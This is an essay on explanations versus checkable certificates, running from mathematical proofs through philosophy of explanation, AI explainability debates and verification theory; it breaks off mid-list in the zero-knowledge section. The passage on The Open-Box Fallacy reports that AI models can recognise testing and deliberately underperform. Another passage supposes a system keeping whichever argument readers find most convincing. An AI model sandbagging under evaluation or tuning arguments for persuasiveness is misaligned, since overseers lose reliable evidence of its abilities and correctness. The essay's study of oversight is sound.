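# Explanations and checkable certificates in what AI systems show their overseers

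## Showing that a claim is true and showing why it is true

Explanations and checkable certificates are two ways of backing up a claim. A certificate is something a doubter can check, such as a proof that a computer program can test line by line. An explanation is an account of why the claim is true. The two often arrive together, and people say "explain your answer" to ask for either. But a person can know for certain that a claim is true without knowing why, or be entirely convinced by an explanation that is wrong. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about the difference for decades, mostly over computer proofs. It now matters to anyone who has to accept or reject an AI system's work without being able to do that work alone.

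### Two proofs about sums of squares

The difference is clearest in mathematics, where two complete and correct proofs of the same theorem can differ in how well they help a reader understand why it is true. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes an example from the ancient Greek mathematician Diophantus. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, then so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, equals both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4².

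One proof expands brackets. Call the numbers a² + b² and c² + d². Then

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c².

Now subtract 2abcd and add it back, which changes nothing, and regroup:

(a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

That is a sum of two squares. With a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2 the formula gives 4² + 7², and swapping c and d gives 1² + 8².

This proof is correct and covers every case. It needs only school algebra, and a careful reader can check it in a minute. Yet in Avigad's view it "leaves the result mysterious". The key step subtracts 2abcd and adds it back, and the only visible reason for trying this is that it works.

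The other proof needs a little theory. Gaussian integers are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. But −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and as far as adding and multiplying go they are indistinguishable: replace i by −i throughout a correct calculation and it stays correct. The replacement turns α = a + bi into a − bi, its *conjugate*, written here as α′. Since the replacement preserves multiplication, the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, (αβ)′ = α′β′. Now define the *norm* of α as N(α) = αα′. Multiplying out gives

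N(α) = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² − i²b² = a² + b²,

so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers. And norms multiply:

N(αβ) = αβ · α′β′ = αα′ · ββ′ = N(α)N(β).

If x and y are norms, then so is xy, and the theorem follows.

The norm proof makes the theorem no more certain than the expansion did, but it also explains why the theorem is true. Sums of two squares no longer look like an arbitrary family of numbers, and the odd formula from the expansion turns out to be ordinary multiplication: (a + bi)(c + di) equals (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, and the two squares in the formula are the squares of this product's real and imaginary parts. The proof also explains why 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways. The number 13 is the norm of both 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i, and multiplying 2 + i by each gives 4 + 7i and 8 − i respectively.

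Someone who has followed the norm proof can also adapt it to numbers of the form a² + 2b² by replacing i with a square root of −2. The rest of the argument stays the same. Someone who has only checked the expansion has to find a new identity. This is close to Avigad's account, in which understanding a proof means being able to justify each inference and also to find the proof and others like it. Avigad mentions that the norm proof tends to produce an "aha moment", but the account is based on what readers can do afterwards. Philosophers disagree about what makes a proof explanatory in general, but this example is clear enough without a theory.

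### The four-colour theorem

Both of those proofs fit on half a page, but the distinction became famous through a dispute over a proof of the four-colour theorem that no one could check by hand. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Francis Guthrie noticed the pattern in 1852 while colouring the counties of England, and in 1879 Alfred Kempe published what looked like a proof.

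Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) retells Kempe's argument. Suppose some maps need a fifth colour, and consider the smallest of them. It must contain a country with at most five neighbours. Without that country the map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. Kempe then puts the country back and swaps colours among the countries around it until one of the four becomes free. Mathematicians believed this argument for eleven years, until Percy Heawood noticed that the swaps can interfere with each other when the country has five neighbours. Heawood was reluctant to report the error, partly because the approach was so elegant. Much of the argument was sound, and every later proof uses its colour-swapping. Kempe had therefore given people real insight into the problem, but also a false belief that it was solved.

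In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken repaired the argument by replacing Kempe's short list of local patterns with a list of 1,482, chosen so that every map in question must contain at least one. A computer confirmed that a version of Kempe's manoeuvre works for each pattern. When Haken presented the proof in Toronto that summer, a packed hall applauded politely. Some people asked how anyone could trust the computer, since a power surge might have made it skip the one pattern that would have invalidated the proof. Others, such as the mathematics writer Ian Stewart, objected that the theorem now looked like a monstrous coincidence, with no visible reason why such a list should exist.

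In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He compared it with what happens to people new to computers, who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that the printout isn't what they wanted.

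This is probably too simple a description of 1976. There were decent grounds for doubt, because part of the proof rested on 487 hand-made rules for showing that the list of patterns was complete. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) notes that apparently nobody ever fully checked these rules independently. Thurston also did not speak for all mathematicians. *As Thurston Says*, which traces the reception of this much-quoted essay, contrasts it with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers and describe their practice very differently.

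Later events support Thurston more, because they removed the doubt about the proof, and mathematicians who wanted more than certainty were still dissatisfied. In 1997 a second team cut the list to 633 patterns. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in Coq, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* that nobody could check the earlier computer code by inspection, and running it again would only repeat any mistake its programmers had made. His version left very little room for reasonable doubt about the theorem. But Thomas, a member of the team that found the 633 patterns, had already called the theorem "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. In 2026 Carsten Thomassen, who had just helped produce another computer proof, this time with 8,202 patterns,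 told Quanta Magazine that he would like a proof without a computer.

Work on a certificate can still bring understanding. Gonthier found that spelling out every logical step forced the discovery of symmetries and simplifications hidden in the informal proof, including what seems to be a new way to define a planar map. The 2026 proof came with a much faster method for colouring maps, though neither result provides the simple reason that Thomassen still wants.

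### Overseers, certificates and explanations

The same distinction applies to the outputs of AI systems. An *overseer* is the person, or the AI model standing in for one, who decides whether to accept an output. An overseer can ask for either kind of justification.

A *certificate* is a justification that a fixed procedure can check, and that settles whether a precisely stated claim is true without having to explain why. Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system for a nursing schedule with two nurses on every shift, nobody working more than four nights in a row, and all approved leave respected. The manager, or a spreadsheet, can check each requirement in turn. If every check passes, the schedule meets the requirements, however the system found it and even if nobody can see why this arrangement works when so many others fail. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated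 proof, criticizes machine-verified but unreadable proofs for carrying a single bit of information, verified or not verified. That may be all the information the manager needs to use the schedule.

A certificate establishes only its *specification*, the exact statement that somebody wrote down, which may differ from what people wanted to know. If nobody thought to require an experienced nurse on each shift, a nursing schedule can pass every check and still leave two trainees alone at night. Klowden and Tao (2026) give a mathematical example in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*. Fermat's last theorem states that for n greater than 2 no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Mathematicians take for granted here that the natural numbers start at 1. An AI system that allows zero could produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false, since 0³ + 1³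 = 1³.

An *explanation* is a justification meant to let the reader understand why a claim is true, or how a system came to make it. For example, a system might read a patient's record, suggest a blood clot in the lung, and add a written rationale: the breathlessness came on suddenly, the patient had just taken a long flight, one calf is swollen, and pneumonia would explain the breathing but not the leg. No fixed procedure can check this rationale, so a doctor has to judge it. But the doctor can consider each stated reason, and may remember that the calf has been swollen since an old injury, which the system had no way of knowing.

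An overseer with a certificate cannot count on turning it into an explanation later. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) distinguishes proofs meant to certify a result from proofs meant to communicate it, and predicts that AI will be much better at translating ordinary proofs into certified ones than at the reverse. Rewriting a formal proof in English is easy, but the English version is just as hard to learn from. Conveying the key ideas requires understanding the mathematical context and the audience.

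### Three questions in one request

An overseer who asks an AI system to explain its answer is asking three questions at once: whether the claim is true, why it is true, and how the system arrived at it. A certificate addresses only whether the claim is true. An explanation may address why it is true or how the system arrived at it, and it is easy to mistake one kind of explanation for the other.

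A system might try thousands of algebraic identities until it finds the one for sums of two squares, then write up the norm proof because similar proofs were in its training data. The proof is a good explanation of why the theorem holds, but not an accurate account of how the system found it. An honest log of the search would provide that account, but readers would not learn from it why the product of two such sums has to be another. With the diagnosis, this gap could do harm. The rationale might be medically sound even though the system had relied on a line in the record showing that a colleague had already ordered a scan for clots. The doctor would be right to accept the answer for this patient but wrong to trust the system with the next one, for whom nobody has ordered a scan.

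Mathematicians have their own reasons for treating the questions as one. Avigad cites Henri Poincaré's observation that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another. Avigad adds that understanding a proof involves seeing a process by which someone *could* have discovered it. When the author is human, that process often overlaps with how the proof was actually found, and the author can fill in the false starts. There is less reason to assume either of an AI system. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes current AI tools, especially proprietary ones, as "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process".

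Leaving aside the system's own history, a justification can be checkable, illuminating, both, or neither. "Checkable" here means that a fixed procedure can settle whether the justification is correct.

| | Illuminating | Not illuminating |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | The norm proof about sums of two squares | A terabyte-long proof, generated by a solver program, that a combinatorial problem has no solution |
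| **Not checkable** | A heuristic argument that treats the primes as randomly scattered and predicts how often they come in close pairs | An AI system's bare statement that it is 95% confident |

Avigad mentions programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a huge logical formula, and that output a proof when no assignment does. A checking program can work through such a proof, but no person could read it. Klowden and Tao describe the opposite case, a "penumbra" of heuristic reasoning around formal proofs. This reasoning helps mathematicians understand why an argument works and where else it might apply, but no proof assistant can certify it.

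Whether an argument explains why a claim is true depends on who is reading it, whereas a checking program returns the same result whoever runs it. Thurston recalled a 1980 workshop where some parts of a proof took two minutes to explain to topologists but an hour's lecture to explain to analysts, while other parts were much quicker to explain to analysts.

### Arguments that readers could not have produced

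For most of the history of mathematics, nobody had to choose between showing that a claim is true and showing why, because people checked proofs by understanding them. Thurston thought mathematicians were rather poor at checking formal correctness and quite good at sensing where an argument is weak, and he attributed the reliability of mathematics to this critical thinking about ideas. Experts came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Klowden and Tao add that a proof is more robust when its strategy is visible. One wrong sign can ruin a long calculation, but a reader who sees how the argument handles its main difficulties can often repair the error.

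All this works when the reader, or at least someone in the reader's community, could have found the argument with time and luck. AI systems now produce arguments that none of them could have found, and Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to meet more and more cases where a theorem can be proved without the reasoning needed to discover and understand the proof. The clearest case so far came in November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis, found with the help of an AI model. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of this proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

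Mathematicians at least had the certificate. When an AI system suggests a diagnosis to a doctor or a strategy to a manager, it usually gives them only an explanation, and it may be better at arguing than they are at finding the flaw in its argument.

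## Philosophical arguments about explanation and verification

A doctor who reads an AI system's rationale for a diagnosis has to judge whether it is a good explanation, which would be easier if there were an agreed account of what makes an explanation good. Philosophers have looked for one largely in mathematics. Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008). The current debate goes back to a 1978 paper by Mark Steiner.

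### Explanation as a property of the proof

Take the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers, 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. One proof uses induction. The formula holds for n = 1, and if it holds for some n then it also holds for n + 1, because n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. Another proof, which legend credits to Gauss as a schoolboy, writes the sum S forwards and backwards:

S = 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) + n

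S = n + (n − 1) + … + 2 + 1

Each column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so 2S = n(n + 1).

Steiner thought that Gauss's proof explains the formula and the induction does not. His criterion uses the idea of a characterizing property, which Weber and Verhoeven (2002), in *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*, describe as a property unique to one object within a family of objects. An explanatory proof refers to such a property of something in the theorem and shows that the result depends on it. Gauss's proof depends on the symmetry of the sum. The induction depends at most on a property of the whole set of natural numbers, which the theorem does not mention. Steiner also expected that changing the property in an explanatory proof, while keeping the same idea, would give a related theorem. For example, when Gauss's proof is adapted to the even numbers 2 + 4 + … + 2n, each column adds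 up to 2n + 2, so the sum is n(n + 1).

Around 1990 the mathematics educator Gila Hanna brought the idea into teaching. Hanna distinguished proofs that prove from proofs that explain, using the same formula as an example, and urged teachers to use the second kind where they can.

Weber and Verhoeven mention one difficulty for Steiner, that he never defined "family". Counterexamples are a bigger problem, and Lange (2016) gives two kinds in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*. The first kind passes Steiner's test but explains little. For example, induction proves that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6, and the proof can be adapted to show that the product of any four is divisible by 24, as the test requires. But the induction explains less than the remark that among three consecutive numbers at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. The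 second kind explains well but fails the test. Lange discusses a theorem about two crossing lines in an isosceles trapezoid that follows from the figure's mirror symmetry. That proof explains the theorem very well, but it can't be adapted to trapezoids that lack the symmetry.

*Functional explanation in mathematics* (Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, 2019) includes an anecdote that suggests a deeper problem. The logician Solomon Feferman once gave Steiner a proof that seemed explanatory and challenged him to find its characterizing property. Steiner found one, but Feferman had already judged the proof explanatory without seeing one, so his judgement must have rested on something else.

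In Philip Kitcher's 1981 account, a proof's explanatory power depends on its relation to other proofs. He holds that to explain is to unify, which means reaching many conclusions from a few strict patterns of argument. Lagrange's work on equations, which Kitcher discusses, illustrates this. By 1770 mathematicians had several tricks for solving cubic and quartic equations, and Lagrange showed that they were all versions of the same method, so it was no coincidence that they all worked.

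Brute-force methods can also unify, which is a problem for Kitcher's account. One can prove the trapezoid theorem, and much other geometry, by giving every point coordinates and working through the algebra. Lange points out that this method ought to do well on Kitcher's account, yet the resulting proofs explain little because they don't identify the feature responsible for the result. Kitcher could reply that the method is too loose to count as one pattern. But then someone has to say how strict a pattern must be, and just counting patterns does not work. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos cite a case where the count ranked three textbook proofs differently than the textbook's authors did.

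Lange's own account begins with whatever is striking about the theorem. His main example comes from the mathematician Paul Zeitz. A machine picks a number p between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and builds a coin that lands heads with probability p. Someone then tosses the coin 2,000 times. The chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2001, the same as for any other number from 0 to 2,000.

The direct proof is a calculation. For n tosses, write C(n, r) for the number of ways to arrange r heads among them. The chance of r heads is then

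C(n, r) ∫₀¹ pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dp.

Repeated integration by parts shows that the integral equals 1/((n + 1)·C(n, r)). The two C(n, r) factors cancel, leaving 1/(n + 1). Zeitz complained that this argument "magically produced" the answer.

Alternatively, the same machine can generate the tosses. For each toss it picks a new number, and the toss counts as heads if that number is below p, which happens with probability p. The machine has now picked n + 1 numbers in the same way, and the number of heads is how many of them are smaller than the first, p. The first number is equally likely to have any rank among them, so every number of heads has the same chance, 1/(n + 1).

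The striking feature of the result was a symmetry, and this proof traces it to a matching symmetry in the setup. For Lange, that is what makes the proof explanatory. On his account, it makes no sense to ask why the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4, beyond asking for a proof, because nothing about that fact stands out. The digits of e, 2.718281828…, have a striking feature, the repeated 1828, but no known way of calculating e has a matching feature. Lange concludes that the repetition has no explanation.

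Salience depends on the observer, and Lange accepts that extraterrestrials who noticed different features should count different proofs as explanatory. Once a feature is salient, though, whether a proof uses it doesn't depend on how readers feel. A more serious objection is that people often look for an explanation before they know which feature needs explaining. D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, give the example of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem that connects pairs of prime numbers in an unexpected way. Gauss called it his "golden theorem" and proved it eight times. He knew that something deep lay behind it, but he could not tell from the number theory of his day what a satisfying explanation would look like.

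### Explanation as an effect on a reader

Other philosophers give a *noetic* account, on which a piece of mathematics explains a fact if it produces the right kind of understanding in someone. The account covers diagrams and theorems as well as proofs, which matters because mathematical explanations need not involve explanatory proofs at all, as D'Alessandro argues in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*.

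Inglis and Mejía-Ramos base their account of explanatory proof on the psychology of memory. Working memory, where conscious thinking happens, holds about seven items at most and loses them within 30 seconds unless the person rehearses them. People get around these limits with schemas, organised bodies of knowledge in long-term memory that a person can use as a single item. The phone number 01123 581321 is hard to remember as eleven digits, but easy for someone who recognises the Fibonacci numbers 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21. On this view, understanding something means having a well-organised schema for it, and a proof is explanatory if it helps a reader build one.

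This would explain why the older theories partly succeed. A characterizing property reminds readers of what they already know, a salient feature directs their attention, and unification merges separate schemas into one. Each of these makes understanding more likely without defining what an explanation is. It also follows that a proof is unlikely to explain anything to a reader who is unfamiliar with the property it relies on.

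D'Alessandro and Lehet agree that explanations are whatever produces understanding, but they deny that schemas are the right kind of understanding. They borrow an example from Lange. On a calculator keypad, take the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal, and type them forwards and then backwards, as in 123321 or 951159. All sixteen numbers that result are divisible by 37. One could check each separately, but there is a reason: the three digits always have the form a, a + d, a + 2d, so the number is

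111111a + 12210d = 1221(91a + 10d),

and 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37. The reader now knows why the result holds, but has learned almost nothing else about these numbers. The four-colour theorem is the opposite case. Graph theorists have a century of well-organised knowledge about colouring maps, and Appel and Haken's computer proof draws on it, but they still don't know why four colours are enough.

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos could reply that a proof has to *improve* a schema to explain anything. D'Alessandro and Lehet object that a proof would then stop being explanatory for anyone who had mastered it. This objection seems answerable, since one could count a proof as explanatory if it would improve the schema of someone who had not mastered it, but the calculator example is harder to answer.

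D'Alessandro and Lehet propose instead that explanations meet specific objectives. A reader may want to see how a result fits into a bigger picture, understand it intuitively, find out what it depends on, or make a surprising fact less surprising. The computer proof of the four-colour theorem meets none of these objectives. It stays within graph theory and consists of a huge case analysis. It rules out counterexamples without giving a positive reason why the theorem is true, and it leaves the fact that four colours are enough as surprising as before. D'Alessandro and Lehet treat whether an explanation meets an objective as a matter of fact, so a reader can wrongly believe that it has.

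Avigad treats understanding, whether of a proof or of anything else, as a set of abilities, and sets aside what happens in the reader's head. The abilities may belong to a student, a research community or a neural network. If a teacher says that a student understands the concept of a group and a colleague asks what that means, the teacher will probably list things the student can do, such as state the definition, recognise examples, tell different types of group apart and apply the standard theorems. Many psychologists and education researchers regard such abilities as outward signs of understanding and want to know what produces them. Avigad thinks a sufficiently detailed description of the abilities, including how some depend on others, would be enough to explain understanding.

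The choice between these accounts affects how an overseer should check an explanation. If explanatory power belonged entirely to the text, an expert could inspect an AI system's rationale once and approve it for every reader. If it depends on the reader, somebody has to find out what each reader gained. Asking them is risky because people can think they understand something when they don't, as Inglis and Mejía-Ramos acknowledge, though they guess that this is "probably quite rare". An AI system that is good at sounding convincing could make it much more common.

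Abilities are easier to test than feelings. A doctor who has read the rationale for a suspected blood clot could be asked to name the findings that would have pointed to pneumonia instead, or to find the mistake in an altered version of the rationale. This would test whether the doctor can reason about the case, but not whether the diagnosis is correct. Kempe's readers might well have passed a similar test, since they learned a usable technique from his failed proof.

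### Doubts about mathematical explanation

Some philosophers think this whole search is a mistake. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that no proof is explanatory in itself. In their view, people who call a proof explanatory mean only that it is the kind of proof they wanted, perhaps because it is clear or gives them extra information. They added that mathematicians "rarely describe themselves as explaining", whereas Steiner had claimed that mathematicians routinely distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that merely demonstrate.

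A later study of research papers, summarised by Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, found that mathematicians do describe their work as explaining, though about half as often as physicists do. Mathematicians who compare proofs of the same statement also tend to agree about which ones explain it, which is evidence against the sceptical view that the label follows individual taste. Lange replies more directly that getting the proof one wanted is not the same as getting an explanation. Someone may want to see all sixteen calculator numbers checked one by one, and can have exactly that, but the check will only make them more curious about why 37 divides every one.

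Defenders of explanation can also point out that mathematicians often prove theorems again. Gauss proved quadratic reciprocity more than once, which would have been unnecessary if a proof only had to establish a truth. Avigad mentions that Richard Dedekind published four versions of his proof of a central theorem in algebraic number theory, and that mathematicians rewrote Dirichlet's 1837 theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions for ninety years. Dissatisfaction with proofs that provide only certainty is also old. Lange quotes the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, in which Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complained that proofs by contradiction force readers to agree without enlightening them.

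This evidence shows that mathematicians want more than certainty, but not that they all want the same thing, because a new proof may be shorter or more general, or may introduce a useful method. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that "explanation" refers to a single property. D'Alessandro and Lehet partly agree, since the objectives they describe have only a family resemblance. On either view, a request to "explain" is vague until the person asking says what they want to be able to see or do.

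### Trusting proofs by understanding them

As Thurston pointed out, mathematicians use their understanding to judge whether a proof is correct. Explanations therefore do more than give insight, which makes them harder to keep apart from certificates. On what philosophers call the standard view, an ordinary proof is correct if someone could in principle expand it into a formal derivation, in which every step follows a fixed rule. Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, accepts this standard and asks how people manage to meet it. This is hard because formal derivations are extremely long and a single wrong step invalidates them. If a derivation has 10,000 steps and a reader has a 99.99% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, the chance of judging them all correctly is only about 37%.

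Avigad answers that people become confident in a proof by understanding it rather than by carrying out anything like a formal check. For instance, they divide a long argument into lemmas and deal with each one separately. He compares this to assembling a machine in parts, fetching components from a shelf or warehouse so that the table never gets too crowded.

If Avigad is right, the same text can explain why a claim is true and be evidence that it is. This blurs the distinction between explanations and certificates, but it doesn't turn explanations into certificates. In his account, the formal derivation remains the standard, and understanding is a fallible way of judging whether one exists. No fixed procedure produces that judgement, and no one can say in advance how often it will be wrong.

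*Epistemic Value of Proof* makes the more radical claim that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. Kempe's argument was incorrect but arguably still had such value. Even when an argument is instructive, an overseer still needs to know whether its conclusion is true.

Mathematicians usually believe what they are trying to prove, and many people with different backgrounds check the important results. Hardly anyone tries to get a false theorem accepted. Under those conditions, a proof that experts find illuminating is probably correct. If an AI system generated thousands of arguments and kept whichever one its readers found most convincing, their finding it illuminating would be weaker evidence that it was correct, even if nobody had intended to deceive them. So the fact that mathematicians can rely on their understanding of each other's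 proofs is not, on its own, a reason for people to rely on their understanding of an AI system's arguments.

### The case for relying on verification alone

Philosophers also disagree about whether people need explanations of AI outputs at all, particularly in medicine, credit and criminal justice. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, opposes the view that reliability is enough, but sets it out in detail. The best argument for that view, from Alex John London, concerns medicine. Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, and judge them by results. If an opaque system detects more disease than an explainable one, choosing the explainable one leaves more patients undiagnosed. A general preference for explanations doesn't seem enough to justify that harm.

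Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma require more of a reliable system than a good test score. The people who build and maintain it must also use methods that experts have reason to trust. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this requirement even if it did well on a test, because experts don't regard facial structure as a reliable indicator of crime. The requirement is sensible, but applying it still takes some explanation. To reject the program despite its score, somebody must know enough about the subject to say why the score is misleading.

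In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people need justifications rather than explanations. They distinguish the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that make the action right. An American appeals court examines the second kind. It checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, but does not investigate what really motivated the judge. Similarly, the main question about a program that allocates donated organs is whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable, which a description of the program's calculations would not settle.

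Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. It is not necessary, since people trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. To show that it is not sufficient, they imagine a completely transparent organ-allocation program that is fair except that it reduces the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. Understanding this program would make people trust it less, but the example also supports the case for transparency. People distrust the program because they can see the rule about cars. If the program were opaque, they would find the rule only if someone thought to compare outcomes by type of car.

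Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, focus on what should permit an organisation to use an AI system. They find it valuable to study a model's internal workings, but think it a mistake to make this the decisive condition. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think. They rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results and liability, and they can withdraw permission. Konrad and colleagues want similar checks for each specific use of an AI system, because a model that does one task well can fail at a very similar one. They require six things:

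- a defined area of use
- outputs that someone can check independently
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- conditions for withdrawing permission

A high score on one cannot make up for the absence of another.

They also cite evidence that knowing what happens inside a model may not help much. In one clinical setting, researchers found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well they could detect information about a hazard inside a model and how well the model's outputs reflected it.

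The comparison with surgeons is limited because a surgeon can answer a colleague's questions before an operation, and medical boards have long experience of how surgeons go wrong. Konrad and colleagues note that AI models often recognise when someone is testing them and can deliberately do worse, so they ask for several independent kinds of evaluator. That helps, but if a system behaves differently under test, evidence about how it reaches its outputs is directly relevant. Their list also leaves more room for explanation than the title suggests, because affected people must be able to obtain reasons in order to appeal.

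### The case for requiring explanations

Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter, but replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when a person has the final say. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help, they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from an AI system that was right 86% of the time, they scored 53.9%, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. Other people rely on AI advice too much. In a study of 181 recruiters, those who had the more accurate of two AI systems made worse decisions and put in less effort.

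These results are evidence against assuming that people who use a system will be as accurate as the system itself, but they are weaker evidence that explanations would help. If the system alone is right 86% of the time and people who consult it are right 53.9% of the time, the obvious way to improve accuracy is to use the system without them. Buijsman notes that the law often requires human oversight in high-risk settings, but that doesn't show that explanations would make the oversight work. He concedes that current explanations generally fall short of what overseers need.

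He has a better argument from accountability. When a decision goes wrong, people need to know why in order to change the right thing. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the motorway. Nobody had anticipated this error, and testing reveals such failures only if the tests happen to include them. People affected by a decision also have a claim to an explanation. Someone who is refused a loan needs reasons in order to contest the refusal or do better next time, and knowing the system's average accuracy doesn't help with either.

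Buijsman's conclusion is more moderate than his title. He would allow opaque systems even for important decisions, as long as a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system's output. For example, a program might prompt a doctor to examine a patient's leg, and the doctor might then diagnose a clot from the examination. He opposes letting the system make the decision while a person merely checks it.

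Both this position and that of Babic and colleagues require reasons that support the decision itself, but neither requires anyone to be able to explain how the system arrived at its output. They differ mainly over who has to supply the reasons, and whether a person who only reviews outputs can do so properly.

Reasons of this kind work best when someone examines every decision. An appeals court can ignore a trial judge's private motives partly because the losing side can appeal the next case too. An overseer who wants to stop reviewing each case must rely on the system to keep making decisions that would pass review, and sound reasons for past decisions are only limited evidence that it will. The overseer then needs outputs that a fixed procedure can check, a record of performance on similar cases, or evidence about how the system actually reaches its answers.

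## Theorems on checking claims without understanding them

Computer scientists have developed much theory about outputs that a fixed procedure can check. Much of it concerns a weak checker that receives answers from a powerful but untrusted source. A person overseeing a capable AI system is in roughly the checker's position. The checker can often become almost certain that an answer is right with far less work than finding the answer would take, and without understanding why it is right.

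### Checking a matrix product

Rusins Freivalds published a simple example in 1977. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices A and B gives a third, in which each entry combines a row of A with a column of B. If the matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, the standard method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the product's million entries, or a billion in total.

Suppose an AI system returns a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix C and claims that AB = C. The overseer tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a random column t of zeros and ones, then calculates Bt, A(Bt) and Ct. If the claim is true, A(Bt) and Ct are equal. Each calculation multiplies a matrix by a column, which takes about a million multiplications, so the check takes about three million.

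A case small enough to do by hand shows how an error comes to light. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the system's answer has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible columns t:

| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
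| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

The wrong answer passes half the time, and no wrong answer of any size passes more often. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. Changing the kth coin from 0 to 1 changes the jth number in Dt by exactly that entry, so at most one of the two outcomes can make that number zero. The check therefore catches the error with probability at least 1/2, however the other coins land. The probability that twenty checks with fresh coins all miss the error is at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. Together, the twenty checks take about sixty million multiplications.

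This is true even if the producer of C knew about the test and wanted to beat it, as long as they submitted C before the overseer tossed the coins. Afterwards the overseer can be confident that C is the product without working out its entries, but has learned nothing about why it is right.

### Interactive proofs

In Freivalds' test the system only has to submit its answer. In an *interactive proof*, which computer scientists introduced in 1985, the party checking the claim (the *verifier*) also sends challenges, usually random ones, to the party making it (the *prover*). The verifier accepts or rejects the claim after seeing the replies. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary written certificate to a proof in a book, which a reader can check but cannot question.

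A good protocol has two properties. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with a small known probability called the soundness error. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover, because soundness covers every possible strategy, including those of a prover with unlimited computing power that knows exactly how the verifier works. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes six families of protocols in which the soundness error is below one in eight million.

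Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in the class PSPACE, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. They include working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. In principle, a powerful prover could convince a weak verifier that a Go position is winning, even though the verifier could examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

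### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised one for map colouring in the 1980s. Some maps need only three colours rather than four, but a colouring with three can be very hard to find. Suppose Peggy has one and wants to convince Victor that it exists without showing it to him.

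1. Peggy shuffles the three colours at random. For example, everything red becomes blue, everything blue becomes green, and everything green becomes red.
2. She writes each country's new colour on a card and seals it in an envelope with the country's name on it.
3. Victor picks two neighbouring countries at random.
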